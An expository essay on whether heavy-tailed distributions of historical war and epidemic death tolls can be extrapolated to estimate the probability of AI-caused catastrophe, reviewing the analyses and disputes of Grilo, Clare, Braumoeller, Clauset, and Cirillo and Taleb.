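# Whether historical death tolls can be extrapolated to AI-caused catastrophe

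## Heavy-tailed death tolls and what it means to extrapolate them

The death tolls of wars, epidemics, earthquakes and storms follow a similar pattern: most events kill few people, and a small number account for most of the deaths. The pattern is regular enough that statisticians can fit a curve to past tolls and use it to calculate the chance of an event larger than any on record. Some writers extend such curves to artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate how likely it is to cause human extinction or a lesser catastrophe (here, an event that kills at least 10% of humanity). Others deny that a curve describing past death tolls also holds for AI, which barely appears among the causes of those deaths.

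Forecasters turn to records of other events because there is a "dearth of empirical data on AI risk" (Perrier, 2025, *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*). They choose a reference class, a set of past events that they treat as similar enough to the one in question, and calculate the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Correlates of War, the dataset behind most statistical work on war, lists 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, and none of them killed 10% of humanity. The base rate of catastrophe in that class is therefore zero, but this is weak evidence about the risk. If every war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of growing that large, 95 wars would still pass without a catastrophe about nine times in ten. A curve fitted to the sizes of all the smaller wars seems to offer more information.

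### Heavy tails and power laws

A distribution has a heavy tail when very large events are common enough to account for much of the total harm. War deaths follow this pattern. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the median interstate war as 7,900 battle deaths and the Second World War as 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. Human height has no heavy tail, since even the tallest adults are less than twice the average. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates the difference with a hypothetical United States where heights still average 1.7 metres but follow a heavy-tailed distribution. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

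Deaths are still concentrated in the worst cases when measured by death fraction, which is an event's deaths divided by the world population at the time. For yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, *Can a conflict cause human extinction* attributes three-quarters of the summed death fractions to the worst 22% of years. No year's death fraction exceeded 1%, so a catastrophe within a single year would be more than ten times worse than any year in the series.

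The exceedance probability of a given size is the chance that an event is at least that large. Under a power law, or Pareto distribution, this probability falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in size. If one in four of the wars that reach 100,000 deaths also reaches a million, then one in four of those reaches ten million, and so on without limit. This makes the power law convenient for extrapolation, because the probability of very large events can be calculated from the frequency of mid-sized ones.

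Whether the odds stay fixed depends on the generating process, meaning the causes and limits that determine how often events happen and how large they grow. For wars, Clauset, Walter and colleagues attribute the heavy tail to escalation. They treat each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by some factor, and find that a further year of fighting carries about a 10% risk that annual deaths will double and a 1% risk that they will grow tenfold or more. A model without escalation produces too few large interstate wars. Civil and interstate wars have much the same dynamics at ordinary sizes, but their tails differ because very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, while interstate wars show no such tendency.

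### Two exponents for one curve

Published work describes the same power law with either of two exponents. The density exponent, usually written α, describes how the probability density, which measures how likely each particular death toll x is, falls in proportion to x^−α. The exceedance exponent, a, describes how the probability of a death toll of at least x falls in proportion to x^−a. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, write this exceedance probability as (x/x_min)^−(α−1), where x_min is the size above which the power law holds, so a equals α minus one. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail under either convention.

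Suppose the density exponent is 1.6, a typical value for wars. A toll of at least ten million is then 10^−0.6, or about 25%, as likely as a toll of at least one million. Using the density exponent in this calculation would wrongly give 10^−1.6, or 2.5%, which is the chance of exactly ten million deaths relative to the chance of exactly one million. The correct figure is ten times larger because there are ten times as many possible tolls between ten million and a hundred million as between one million and ten million.

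The mistake grows the further the death toll is extrapolated. Eight billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, is about 480 times the battle deaths of the Second World War. With a density exponent of 1.6, a war that reaches the Second World War's toll has about one chance in 41 of reaching eight billion, but the mistaken calculation gives one in 20,000.

The two exponents are easy to confuse because the same data are reported with both. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Rah Power Laws*, lists the intensity of wars with a power of 0.7, while his source, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, gives 1.7. Hanson's convention, the exceedance exponent, is useful because the few largest events account for most of the total when it is below 1, and the many small ones do when it is above 1. Most death tolls have exceedance exponents below 1. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016)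 reports density exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 in three conflict datasets, 1.51 for earthquakes, 1.65 for storms and 1.48 for all disasters together, which correspond to exceedance exponents of roughly 0.5 to 0.65. An exceedance exponent of 1 or less also implies an infinite average death toll. This is impossible in a finite population, so Cirillo and Taleb, in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), put an upper bound on deaths.

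### From past events to a number

Every extrapolation of this kind chooses a set of events, fits a tail to their sizes, and reads off a size beyond the data.

Extrapolating from a set of past events assumes that the same process produces both those events and the one in question, and that the list is reasonably complete. These assumptions are contentious even for wars. For the 19th and early 20th centuries, Correlates of War includes only wars between powers that Britain or France recognised as states. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, prefer Project Mars, a dataset of conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that drops this requirement and includes 252 wars, compared with 95 in Correlates of War. Death tolls also depend on which deaths are counted. Project Mars lists roughly 100,000 killed in action for the Taiping rebellion in 19th-century China, while estimates of its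 total deaths run to tens of millions.

The extrapolation also depends on whether the data count whole wars or separate events within a war. For events within a single war, *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) finds density exponents spread around 2.5, and *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* finds most values between 2.5 and 3.5, though with weak statistical support. At an exponent of 2.5, a toll at least ten times larger is about 3% as likely, compared with 25% at the exponent of 1.6 for whole wars. A forecaster using conflict data must therefore decide whether an AI catastrophe is more like one attack or more like a war that escalates, and that choice changes the estimated probability about eightfold for each tenfold increase in deaths.

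Researchers must also choose whether to count deaths or measure them as a fraction of world population. Extinction is defined by the fraction killed. But Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes everyone contributes equally to violence wherever they live, as if doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen proportionally worse.

Fitting the tail means setting a threshold, dropping the smaller events and finding the curve under which the remaining sizes are most probable. For interstate wars, Clauset finds a threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, which leaves 51 wars, and a density exponent of 1.53. An alternative is the generalised Pareto distribution, which extreme value theory (the statistics of rare extremes) recommends for tails. Mokhov (2019) fits it to wars since the year 768 in *Statistics of War Casualties*. The distribution has a power-law tail if its shape parameter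 is positive, an exponential tail if it is zero and a tail with a finite end if it is negative. However, the theory justifies using this distribution only in the limit of ever higher thresholds, which leave fewer events to fit.

Either fit normally treats the events as independent draws from a stationary process, meaning one that does not change over the period studied and forecast. Clauset finds the 95 wars consistent with stationarity, but the test is weak because the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century before it stood out from chance. Using the larger Project Mars list, Spagat and colleagues find a dramatic drop in the frequency of wars after 1950, so the conclusion about stationarity depends partly on which events are included.

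Estimating the chance of a war larger than any in the data assumes that the fitted curve continues to that size. A war with a billion battle deaths would kill about an eighth of humanity. On Clauset's curve, a war that passes the threshold of 7,061 deaths has a chance of (1,000,000,000/7,061)^−0.53, or about one in 540, of growing that large. Just over half of all interstate wars pass the threshold, so the chance per war is about one in 1,000. A new war starts every 1.91 years on average, so billion-death wars would be about 1,900 years apart on average, with a median wait of roughly 1,300 years. Clauset's own simulations gave a median of 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of a wait under 400 years and a 95% chance of one under 11,000, according to Nautilus' *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*.

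Clauset told Nautilus that "no one should use the likelihood of these events as predictions", and gave a reason to doubt the curve. Human history is easily long enough to include the expected wait for a war that kills a billion people, yet no such war has occurred, so he argued that the rules of conflict must have changed at some point. This argument is weaker than it looks, because world population passed one billion only around 1800 and no earlier war could have killed that many, although the end of that limit was itself a change in the rules.

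### Rival curves beyond the data

A power law is only one of several curves that fit the death tolls of past wars. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman tested several on 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measuring each war by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations. They could rule out the exponential, which has no heavy tail, but could not distinguish the power law from a lognormal (on which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve), a stretched exponential, or a power law with a cut-off that makes the largest events rarer. All three alternatives fitted slightly better than the power law, but by margins that chance could easily produce. In a footnote they warn that conclusions about rare events "can differ enormously even if the forms are indistinguishable" within the data.

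The table gives illustrative calculations for Clauset's interstate wars. The power law has a density exponent of 1.53. The lognormal matches it at 7,061 deaths and again at the toll of the Second World War. Between those points they differ by at most about 11 percentage points, which is too small a gap to detect reliably with 51 wars. The truncated power law multiplies the power law by e^(−x/100 million), making tolls far above 100 million very rare.

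| Chance that a war above 7,061 battle deaths reaches | 16.6 million | 1 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1 in 61 | 1 in 540 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Lognormal | 1 in 61 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Truncated power law | 1 in 72 | 1 in 12 million | effectively zero |

Whether war deaths follow a power law or a lognormal matters less here than whether the distribution has a cut-off. Switching between the two curves changes the estimated probability by a factor of three at a billion deaths and eight at eight billion. A cut-off at 100 million deaths barely changes the odds of another war as deadly as the Second World War, but makes extinction by war almost impossible. The Second World War is the only war of its size on record, so the data cannot show whether such a cut-off exists.

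Distributions that fit the same data can give different probabilities even for events a short way beyond it. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimated the probability that the period from 1968 to 2007 would contain an attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001 in New York, which killed almost six times as many people as the next largest. Curves that all fitted the smaller attacks gave 30% (power law), 19% (stretched exponential) and 11% (lognormal). Estimates differ far more at the scale of human extinction. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, Vasco Grilo found 102 close-fitting distributions that gave yearly extinction risks from zero to 15.7%.

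Cut-offs in event size follow no general rule across other hazards. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) finds no truncation for Californian earthquakes, finds a truncated power law for tropical cyclones, and finds that truncated lognormals describe wildfires better. The size of the physical system usually limits the largest events, so arguing for or against a cut-off requires knowledge of the system.

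### Frequency, size and cause

A curve of event sizes gives the chance that an event grows large once it has begun. Calculating the yearly chance of an AI-caused catastrophe also requires the number of events per year and the share of the largest ones that AI causes. Writers often quote one of these quantities as if it were another. On Clauset's curve, the chance of a billion-death war is 0.1% per war, which is the same risk as 0.05% per year or 5% per century.

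The frequency of harmful events can change independently of their size. Clauset and Woodard kept their power law for attack sizes and varied only the number of deadly attacks. The chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 within a decade was 12% at 400 attacks a year, 46% at 2,000 and 94% at 10,000. For AI, frequency and size may already be moving in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, judges that incidents per unit of use are falling while the largest possible loss from one incident is rising. *Dark Speculation* (2025) models AI harm using a rate of events and a separate distribution of losses, and treats being able to specify the loss distribution as a precondition for the method.

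The share that AI causes is the hardest of these quantities to obtain, because curves of war deaths don't show it. If AI were responsible for 1% of wars that kill a billion people, Clauset's curve would imply a yearly chance of about one in 190,000 for such an AI-caused war. This calculation treats AI as another way for a war to start or escalate. If AI instead brings a new kind of event, with its own frequency and range of sizes, its risk adds to the risk from war. The right description is then a mixture model, a distribution made of two or more processes, and the historical record covers only one of them.

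Grilo and others who think history makes AI-caused extinction very unlikely expect the probability of larger death tolls to start falling faster well before the toll reaches the whole population. They ask for extraordinary evidence before moving far from the resulting estimate. Writers who think the record already implies a substantial risk answer that, with tails this heavy, the worst event so far is a poor guide to the worst that could happen. Those who expect advanced AI to depart from the historical pattern reject past wars and plagues as a reference class, because none involved an adversary more capable than people. Others doubt that history can give a probability at all, because the answer depends on assumptions about the far tail that no existing data can test.

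## The view that history makes AI-caused extinction very unlikely

This view rests on two premises. The first is that the worst recorded events fell far short of killing everyone. Vasco Grilo estimates that just under 1% of humanity died in the worst year of conflict since 1400, so an event that ended the species within a year would have to be about a hundred times as deadly. The second is that larger death tolls become much less likely well before they reach the whole population. If both premises hold, the starting probability of extinction is tiny, and anyone who argues for a high one needs very strong evidence. Grilo applies this argument to AI, biological and nuclear conflict. He thinks other people's risk estimates are so high in large part because they give the historical record too little weight.

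People who hold this view estimate a far lower risk than those who are alarmed. Grilo has guessed the chance of human extinction over ten years at one in ten million, and on another occasion at one in a million, roughly his chance of being killed by lightning in that time. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the ten-year figure above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His estimate is at least 100,000 times higher than either of Grilo's.

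### Two centuries of war deaths

Grilo's smallest published figure for war comes from the Correlates of War data for 1816 to 2014. For each year, he divided the number of combatants who died from fighting, disease and starvation by world population, then kept the worst tenth of years. In the worst year, 0.15% of humanity died as combatants, or 0.3% in all if civilians died in equal numbers, as he assumes. He then fitted 111 types of distribution to the logarithms of these death fractions and used each to calculate the chance of everyone dying in a given year. The median across the 100 best-fitting distributions is 6.36×10^-14 a year, or about one in 16 trillion. If combatants make up only 10% of war deaths, the median rises to 9×10^-10.

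A simple power law fitted to the same years gives 0.0122% a year, or about one in 8,200, which is two billion times higher than the preferred figure. It is almost identical to the 0.0124% a year implied by the war estimate of Stephen Clare, a researcher who thinks history already shows a substantial risk. The generalised Pareto distribution gives exactly zero, because its best fit has an upper limit below the whole population.

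These numbers rest on little data. A tenth of 199 years is about 20 years, and 12 of those fall in the two World Wars. Grilo scored each curve against a histogram with only four or five bars, because he set the number of bars to the square root of the number of data points. Many flexible curves can match so few bars almost perfectly, so about a hundred did, even though they gave wildly different estimates of extinction risk. Clauset told Grilo that this measure of fit does not identify good fits to heavy-tailed data. He recommended first testing which curves are statistically plausible, then treating those that pass as an ensemble. Grilo accepts that his figure could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

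Clare also objected that the fits treat every year as an independent draw. Years within one war are not independent, because a war that continues from one year to the next makes both years deadly, as in 1942 and 1943. Twelve years of world war are therefore closer to two data points than to twelve. Assuming independence also understates the risk of a long run of bad years. A war that killed half the survivors every year would reduce eight billion people to none in about 33 years, but a model of independent years would treat this as 33 unrelated disasters.

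Grilo defends the yearly unit by arguing that a war that killed eight billion people over a century would not end humanity if enough children were born meanwhile. World population grew by almost 5% between 1939 and 1945. He also points out that his power law, fitted to years, agrees with Clare's figure, which comes from a power law fitted to whole wars. This agreement covers only the power law. It doesn't show that the steeper curves, which produce the tiny median, would give the same answer if he fitted them to wars.

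### Six centuries of conflict

Grilo's later analysis, *Can a conflict cause human extinction*, uses the Conflict Catalog, a dataset by Peter Brecke that runs from 1400 to 2000 and includes civilian deaths. The dataset misses many early conflicts, so Grilo scaled up the recorded deaths, assuming that it captures 4% of deaths in 1400, 10% in 1700, 22.5% in 1800, 90% in 1900 and all of them in 2000. These shares follow Brecke's own guesses, which he warned were little better than wild. After the correction, the largest annual death fraction is 0.992%, and the worst years fall in the first half of the 17th century, during the Thirty Years' War. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the World Wars.

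The same library of distributions again gave a median extinction probability of zero, with a 95th percentile of about 5% a year. Grilo rightly dismisses the 5%, since humanity would have had almost no chance of surviving 601 years at that rate. But survival is only weak evidence against smaller risks. At the power law's 0.0122% a year, humanity would have had a 93% chance of surviving that long.

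On the Conflict Catalog data, the simple power law gave an annual probability of zero, while the generalised Pareto distribution gave 0.035%. On the other dataset, the generalised Pareto was the one that gave zero. Grilo sets the 0.035% figure aside because the curve visibly fits worse, even though it scored slightly better on his measure of fit. Because the results were unstable, he put more weight on another method, fitting power laws to successively smaller groups of the worst years.

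| Lowest annual death fraction included | Years in the fit | Yearly probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.034% | about 287 | about 0.012% |
| 0.1% | about 132 | about 0.001% |
| 0.395% | 33 | 1.7×10^-10 |
| slightly higher | 32 | 9.0×10^-12 |

Grilo's main evidence that the tail thins out is that, above a death fraction of about 0.1%, worse years become rare much faster than a single power law would predict. He argues that the worst years should get the most weight in a forecast of extinction, and that 32 of them are enough for a reliable fit.

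Those 32 points are less informative than they look. Dropping one year from the 33 changes the answer nineteenfold. Thirty of the years lie between about 0.6% and 1%, and the Thirty Years' War spanned 31 calendar years, so most of the points probably come from that one war. A power law fitted to a cluster of nearly equal values is extremely steep. Grilo's result implies an exceedance exponent above 4, which makes a year ten times worse more than 10,000 times rarer. The exponent for whole conflicts and other disasters is roughly 0.5 to 0.65. Much of the steepness of Grilo's result may reflect how the deaths in one long war are spread across its years. According to *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, ignoring how researchers compile conflict datasets can make a power law seem to fail when it holds.

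Clauset similarly argued that the largest events in any sample are the noisiest part of the data, and that even a true power law will often seem to bend downwards there. Grilo answered that noisy data are a reason to rely more on prior expectations, and that the tail has to fall away at some point because deaths cannot exceed the population. That limit is real, but it doesn't establish where the bend begins. It could begin at 2% of humanity or at 90%, and the extinction probability depends almost entirely on where it does.

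### Disease is less reassuring

Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, ran the same tail fits on epidemics from 1500 to 2023 and came to a different conclusion. The two worst years were 1520 and 1519, when Old World diseases were spreading through the Americas and, by his estimate, disease killed 10.3% and 10.1% of humanity. Both years count as catastrophes, and extinction would require only about ten times the death rate of 1520.

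The estimated probability of extinction also did not fall consistently as the fits were limited to deadlier years. Fits to all years with a death fraction above about 0.2% gave an extinction probability of 0.02% a year, and fits to those above 1.3% gave 0.08%. Fits to the worst six years gave about one in a million, the worst three about one in 90,000, and the worst two 10^-34. Grilo does not accept the last figure because two data points are too few to support it. He concludes that, based on the historical record alone, a pandemic could possibly cause human extinction.

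These numbers are sensitive to assumptions and could be too high or too low. Grilo assumed that the data capture only about 6% of epidemic deaths in 1520, so he multiplied the recorded toll by almost 16. He also spread each epidemic's deaths evenly over its duration, which is why the four years from 1545 to 1548 all come out between 7.3% and 7.4% and why the fits change a lot when he adds or removes them. Joshua Blake, who had processed the same dataset differently, told him that a power law with a cut-off fitted well and gave much lower probabilities for extreme tolls.

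Jeff Kaufman objected to the comparison itself because the deaths of the 1500s followed contact between populations that had long lived apart, and no isolated population of that size exists today. The record also contains no large engineered pandemic, which Kaufman considers the bigger worry. Grilo agreed with the first point and put the annual risk of extinction from a natural pandemic below 10^-10, about two million times lower than the 0.02% from his own curve. The argument about isolated populations is good, but it is about causes, and Grilo lowered his estimate by six orders of magnitude because of it. People who expect AI to be dangerous are asking for a similarly large change in the opposite direction.

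Yearly figures also understate the size of past events. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, counted whole events in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* and found 17 that killed at least 1% of humanity in under a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. None came near killing everyone, so the first premise still holds, though by a smaller margin than in the war data.

### Mean or median

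Most of the difference between one in 16 trillion and one in 8,200 comes from how Grilo combines his curves. He takes the median, but Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that he should take something close to the mean.

Greenblatt's reason follows from the rules of probability. The curves contradict each other, so at most one of them is right. If curve i has a probability w_i of being right and gives extinction a probability p_i, the overall probability is the weighted mean, the sum of w_i × p_i. A curve that gives a high risk therefore matters in proportion to its credibility, even if dozens of others give a risk of zero, and taking the median loses that information.

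Grilo's estimate of the annual probability of extinction depends heavily on whether he takes the mean or the median of his models. The mean of his 33 best-fitting curves for war deaths is about 10^-13 a year. The 34th curve gives 0.0219%, so including it raises the mean to about 6×10^-6, an increase of more than 50 million times. Over the best 100 curves, the mean is 0.13% a year and the median is 6.36×10^-14. Grilo thinks a single outlier should not outweigh 33 other models, but Greenblatt thinks it should in the study of extreme events. Grilo asked Jaime Sevilla, who has written on how to combine forecasts, and Sevilla also favoured the mean. In Sevilla's view, a result like this shows that most of the uncertainty comes from the possibility of a heavy tail, and that ruling it out is the priority.

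Such a large gap appears only when the models disagree by many orders of magnitude. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) pooled estimates for known extinction threats such as asteroids, supernovae and biological attacks. The weighted arithmetic mean was 0.00539%, about fifteen times the weighted geometric mean (0.000365%), which gives less influence to high values.

Grilo grants much of the theory against the median but defends it by pointing to forecasting practice. Medians have beaten means on questions at the forecasting site Metaculus, and the forecasting group Samotsvety has dropped its highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the rest. But a forecaster has usually weighed several models before giving a number, whereas each of Grilo's curves is a single model. The number of thin-tailed and heavy-tailed curves in the pool depends on which ones the programmers of a statistics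 library happened to include. The median is also zero until the pool contains at least 84 curves, so his result of 6.36×10^-14 partly reflects the decision to stop at 100.

The simple mean is also wrong. Five of the curves that fitted war deaths closely gave an extinction risk above 1% a year, and at a constant 1% humanity would have had less than one chance in 400 of surviving since 1400, so those curves deserve almost no weight. But removing them does not bring the risk down to Grilo's preferred figure of 6.36×10^-14 a year. If the simple power law has a 1% chance of being right and every other curve gives zero risk, the risk is 1.2×10^-6 a year, about 19 million times Grilo's figure. Reaching his figure would require giving the power law a weight of about one in two billion, which 20 years of data cannot justify.

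Grilo has a better argument against the high estimates, and it does not depend on medians. He calculates that the yearly risk of extinction by war can reach 0.0122% only if a war that kills at least 10% of humanity within a year has at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone. He finds that far too high. Clare found the framing persuasive, called 14.8% high "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and suggested that his own estimate might be ten times too large. Grilo noted that Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe killing 10% of humanity would go on to kill 95%, and 10% for a biological one. Killing the last 5% may be the hardest part, so those forecasts are compatible with an extinction risk well below Clare's, but they do not support one that is billions of times lower.

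### How small a probability a few centuries can support

Clare also objected to how small the number was. A yearly risk of 6.36×10^-14 amounts to one extinction-level war in almost 16 trillion years. Raising that estimate to one in a million a year would require evidence about 16 million times more likely under the higher risk than under the lower one. Clare thought a starting estimate so hard to revise must contain a mistake, given that a nuclear-armed state was at war in Ukraine and the world's arsenals held more than 12,000 warheads.

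Grilo replied that intuition is a poor judge of rare events. People tend to give anything they don't understand a probability between 1% and 99%, and Clare's sense that the figure is absurd may be another example. He has a point about intuition, but 601 years without an extinction are only enough to rule out risks above about 0.5% a year at the 95% confidence level. Getting from 0.5% down to 10^-13 depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the data.

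Another critic, who writes as Linch, argued that no reading of history could push the prior far below one in a billion a year, given that only about four billion species have ever existed. Grilo replied that our species is less than about a million years old, yet nobody concludes that a child born in 2024 has a one-in-a-million chance of growing tall enough to reach the Sun. Linch agreed, but said this was because bones, muscles, food supply and the length of a human life all prevent such growth, which people would know without fitting a curve to heights. Linch would not bet at a million to one against a child born that year reaching 2.42 metres based on the curve alone. No comparable knowledge sets an upper limit on how many people a conflict can kill. Grilo conceded that it is unclear whether the historical tail puts the yearly risk from conflict above or below one in a billion.

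Greenblatt tested the method on asteroids, which have killed very few people in the past 200 years. A curve fitted to those deaths would give an absurdly low chance of an impact that kills a billion people. Astronomers know the chance is higher because they have other evidence, such as counts of asteroids. Greenblatt argued that either evidence often changes estimates this much or the method produces bad priors. Grilo replied that extrapolation gets less reliable with distance. The death toll in the worst year of war was about 2.5 orders of magnitude below extinction, while the toll in the worst year for asteroids was at least seven below. He added that a physical model puts the extinction risk from asteroids and comets at only 2.2×10^-14 a year. But Greenblatt had asked about a billion deaths, which a much smaller and more frequent impact could cause.

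Some forecasters go further than Grilo. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Taken literally, that is an estimate no evidence could change. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh instead treats the lack of precedent as a source of deep uncertainty, since extinction would require events that history shows to be very improbable or that have never happened.

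Grilo's final answer to the objection is that he never meant 6.36×10^-14 as his best guess, or as a number that anyone should formally update from, though he sees some merit in using it as a preliminary guess. His own model of nuclear war, which is based on causes instead of past death tolls, gives an extinction risk of 5.5×10^-10 a year, almost 9,000 times higher. This answer makes his position more reasonable but weakens the third premise. The demand for extraordinary evidence depends on how small the starting number is. If nobody should start from 6.36×10^-14, that number cannot determine how much evidence a higher estimate needs.

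### From war deaths to AI

A commenter on the war analysis parodied it by arguing that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone because AI is a machine, and machines have killed only a tiny fraction of humanity in traffic and factory accidents. The commenter thought this argument was obviously flawed because advanced AI does not belong in the same category as cars, and suspected that people who fear an extinction-level war also have in mind something unlike previous wars.

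Grilo accepted that the parody fails but argued that his own analysis does not share the flaw, because past wars resemble future wars much more closely than car accidents resemble advanced AI. He noted that weapons have improved since 1400 without a clear upward trend in the share of humanity that conflict kills. For AI in general, he thinks the best reference class is the extinction of other species, often caused by a new species to which they had no chance to adapt. He still holds that past wars and terrorist attacks are strong evidence that an AI-enabled war or terrorist attack will not end humanity. But he told Clare that a yearly extinction risk from AI as low as 6.36×10^-14 would not make sense, and that the possibility of AI killing everyone is a separate question from great-power war.

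His guesses for extinction from any cause, including AI, are therefore much higher. One in ten million over ten years is about 10^-8 a year, roughly 157,000 times his figure for war. That is still very low by the standards of people who work on AI risk, but the fitted curves do little to support it.

Grilo based his ten-year guess of one in ten million on how long mammal species survive. A typical one lasts about a million years, which gives a risk of one in 100,000 per decade. He lowered this a hundredfold because humans live all over the globe and because the usual causes of mammal extinctions, competition from other species and climate change, seem much less threatening to people. He would raise the estimate substantially if AI killed a million people in one year, or if a quantitative model with empirical inputs gave a high risk. Lowering the estimate because competition seems less threatening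 is hard to reconcile with his answer to the parody, where he compared advanced AI to a new species and said the greatest danger it poses is natural selection favouring AIs over humans.

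## The view that history already shows a substantial risk

Other writers find much the same records alarming, because they expect the largest events to be missing from any record only a few centuries long. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller drew this conclusion from the sizes of wars, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb drew it from wars and epidemics, and Jacob Steinhardt drew it from catastrophes of every kind. Only Steinhardt went on to estimate a risk from AI.

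### War sizes extended to eight billion deaths

In his 2019 book *Only the Dead*, Braumoeller fitted a power law to the battle deaths of wars since 1816. On his curve, a war that passes the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths has about a 1 in 100 chance of matching the First World War and a 1 in 200 chance of being twice as deadly as the Second. The curve also gives such a war at least a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching eight billion deaths. Clauset's curve for interstate wars gives almost the same figure, but both men used the Correlates of War data, so the two results are not independent.

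Braumoeller thought only chance separates a small war from a huge one. He explained in the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war* that leaders hate to lose, so they make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable but together can produce a catastrophic war nobody intended. The escalation model of Clauset and colleagues has a similar logic.

Stephen Clare combined Braumoeller's curve with the frequency of wars to estimate the chance of a war causing human extinction by 2100. Wars have broken out about once every two years, which implies about 38 more by then. If each has a 3 in 10,000 chance of reaching eight billion battle deaths, the chance that at least one does is 1.2%. Clare doubled the per-war figure because wars also kill civilians, so humanity would be extinct before battle deaths reached eight billion. That raises the total to 2.3%.

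Clare also gave 65% credence to war having become less likely since 1945. He assumed that wars would then be 80% rarer and half as likely to escalate to extinction, which leaves a risk of 0.23%. The weighted average is 0.35 × 2.3% + 0.65 × 0.23%, or just under 1% by 2100. This is the 0.0124% a year that Vasco Grilo reproduced with a power law, though his preferred fits give a risk billions of times lower. Clare's model also gives about an 8% chance of a war twice as deadly as the Second World War.

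The extinction figure depends on extending the curve far beyond the data. Spagat, reviewing Braumoeller's book, objected that Braumoeller was too confident in extending his power law two or even three orders of magnitude past the largest war. Spagat favours cautious extrapolation but found the predictions of annihilation far from convincing. On Braumoeller's curve, about one in 17 wars that became twice as deadly as the Second World War would go on to kill eight billion people, which is hard to believe. Clare had doubts too, because he could not see how the Second World War could have kept escalating until it killed every Australian farmer.

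Five Samotsvety forecasters reviewed Clare's numbers and put the chance of an extinction-level war at 0.1%, a tenth of his estimate. But they put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at 25%, compared with his estimate of about 10%. They therefore thought a war of that size was less likely to lead to extinction than he did, which implies a steeper tail than Braumoeller's.

Clare and a co-author later looked for anything that would stop a war from growing to that size. They found no technological limit, because nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and military AI together might be able to kill everyone. This removes one reason to expect the curve to end early, but it isn't evidence that the curve continues.

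### Cirillo and Taleb's shadow mean

A plain power law gives some probability to wars that kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb designed a method to avoid this. Their study, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, covers 565 conflicts between AD 1 and 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people.

They begin by scaling every death toll to a modern population of 7.2 billion. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, about 5% of humanity, which scales to roughly 390 million today. They then stretch the scale so that it has no upper end. If Y is the scaled toll, H the world population and L the smallest toll in the analysis, the new variable is

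Z = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L)).

For ordinary wars, Z and Y are almost equal. The Second World War's scaled toll, Y, is 228 million, which gives a Z of 232 million. The gap grows for larger tolls. If half of humanity died, Z would be 5 billion, and if 90% died, it would be almost 17 billion. Z goes to infinity as Y approaches the whole population. Because Z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can use the standard theory of heavy tails, which assumes a variable of that kind.

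The next step is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to Z, using only scaled tolls above 145,000. The estimated shape parameter is 1.59, with a standard error of 0.13. The exceedance exponent is its reciprocal, about 0.63, which is close to the values for other conflict data. Because this exponent is below 1, Z has an infinite mean.

Finally, they convert the fitted curve back to actual deaths, which must have a finite mean. They call this the shadow mean. It is the average toll that the fitted tail implies, including events too rare to have happened yet. For wars above the threshold, it is 36.9 million deaths, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. The recorded average is lower because most samples are too short to contain the enormous events that contribute much of the shadow mean. At other thresholds, the shadow mean is between 1.85 and 2.9 times the recorded average.

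The shadow mean is an expected death toll, and Cirillo and Taleb don't convert it into a probability of extinction. Their published parameters imply that roughly one in 130 wars above the threshold would kill at least a tenth of humanity and one in 900 would kill at least nine-tenths. About one in seven of the wars that killed a tenth would therefore go on to kill nine-tenths. No war in the data killed more than 19% of humanity, the figure for China's Three Kingdoms period, so this ratio comes from the formula rather than from observed wars. Cirillo and Taleb also warn that people now have the technology and the connections to annihilate everyone, but this is a separate argument about modern conditions.

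### The dispute over epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) applied the same method to 72 epidemics from 429 BC to 2020 and concluded that pandemics carry a potentially existential risk. Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. The estimated shape parameter was 1.62, but with so few events the standard error was 0.52, so the true value could easily be below 1. The shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million.

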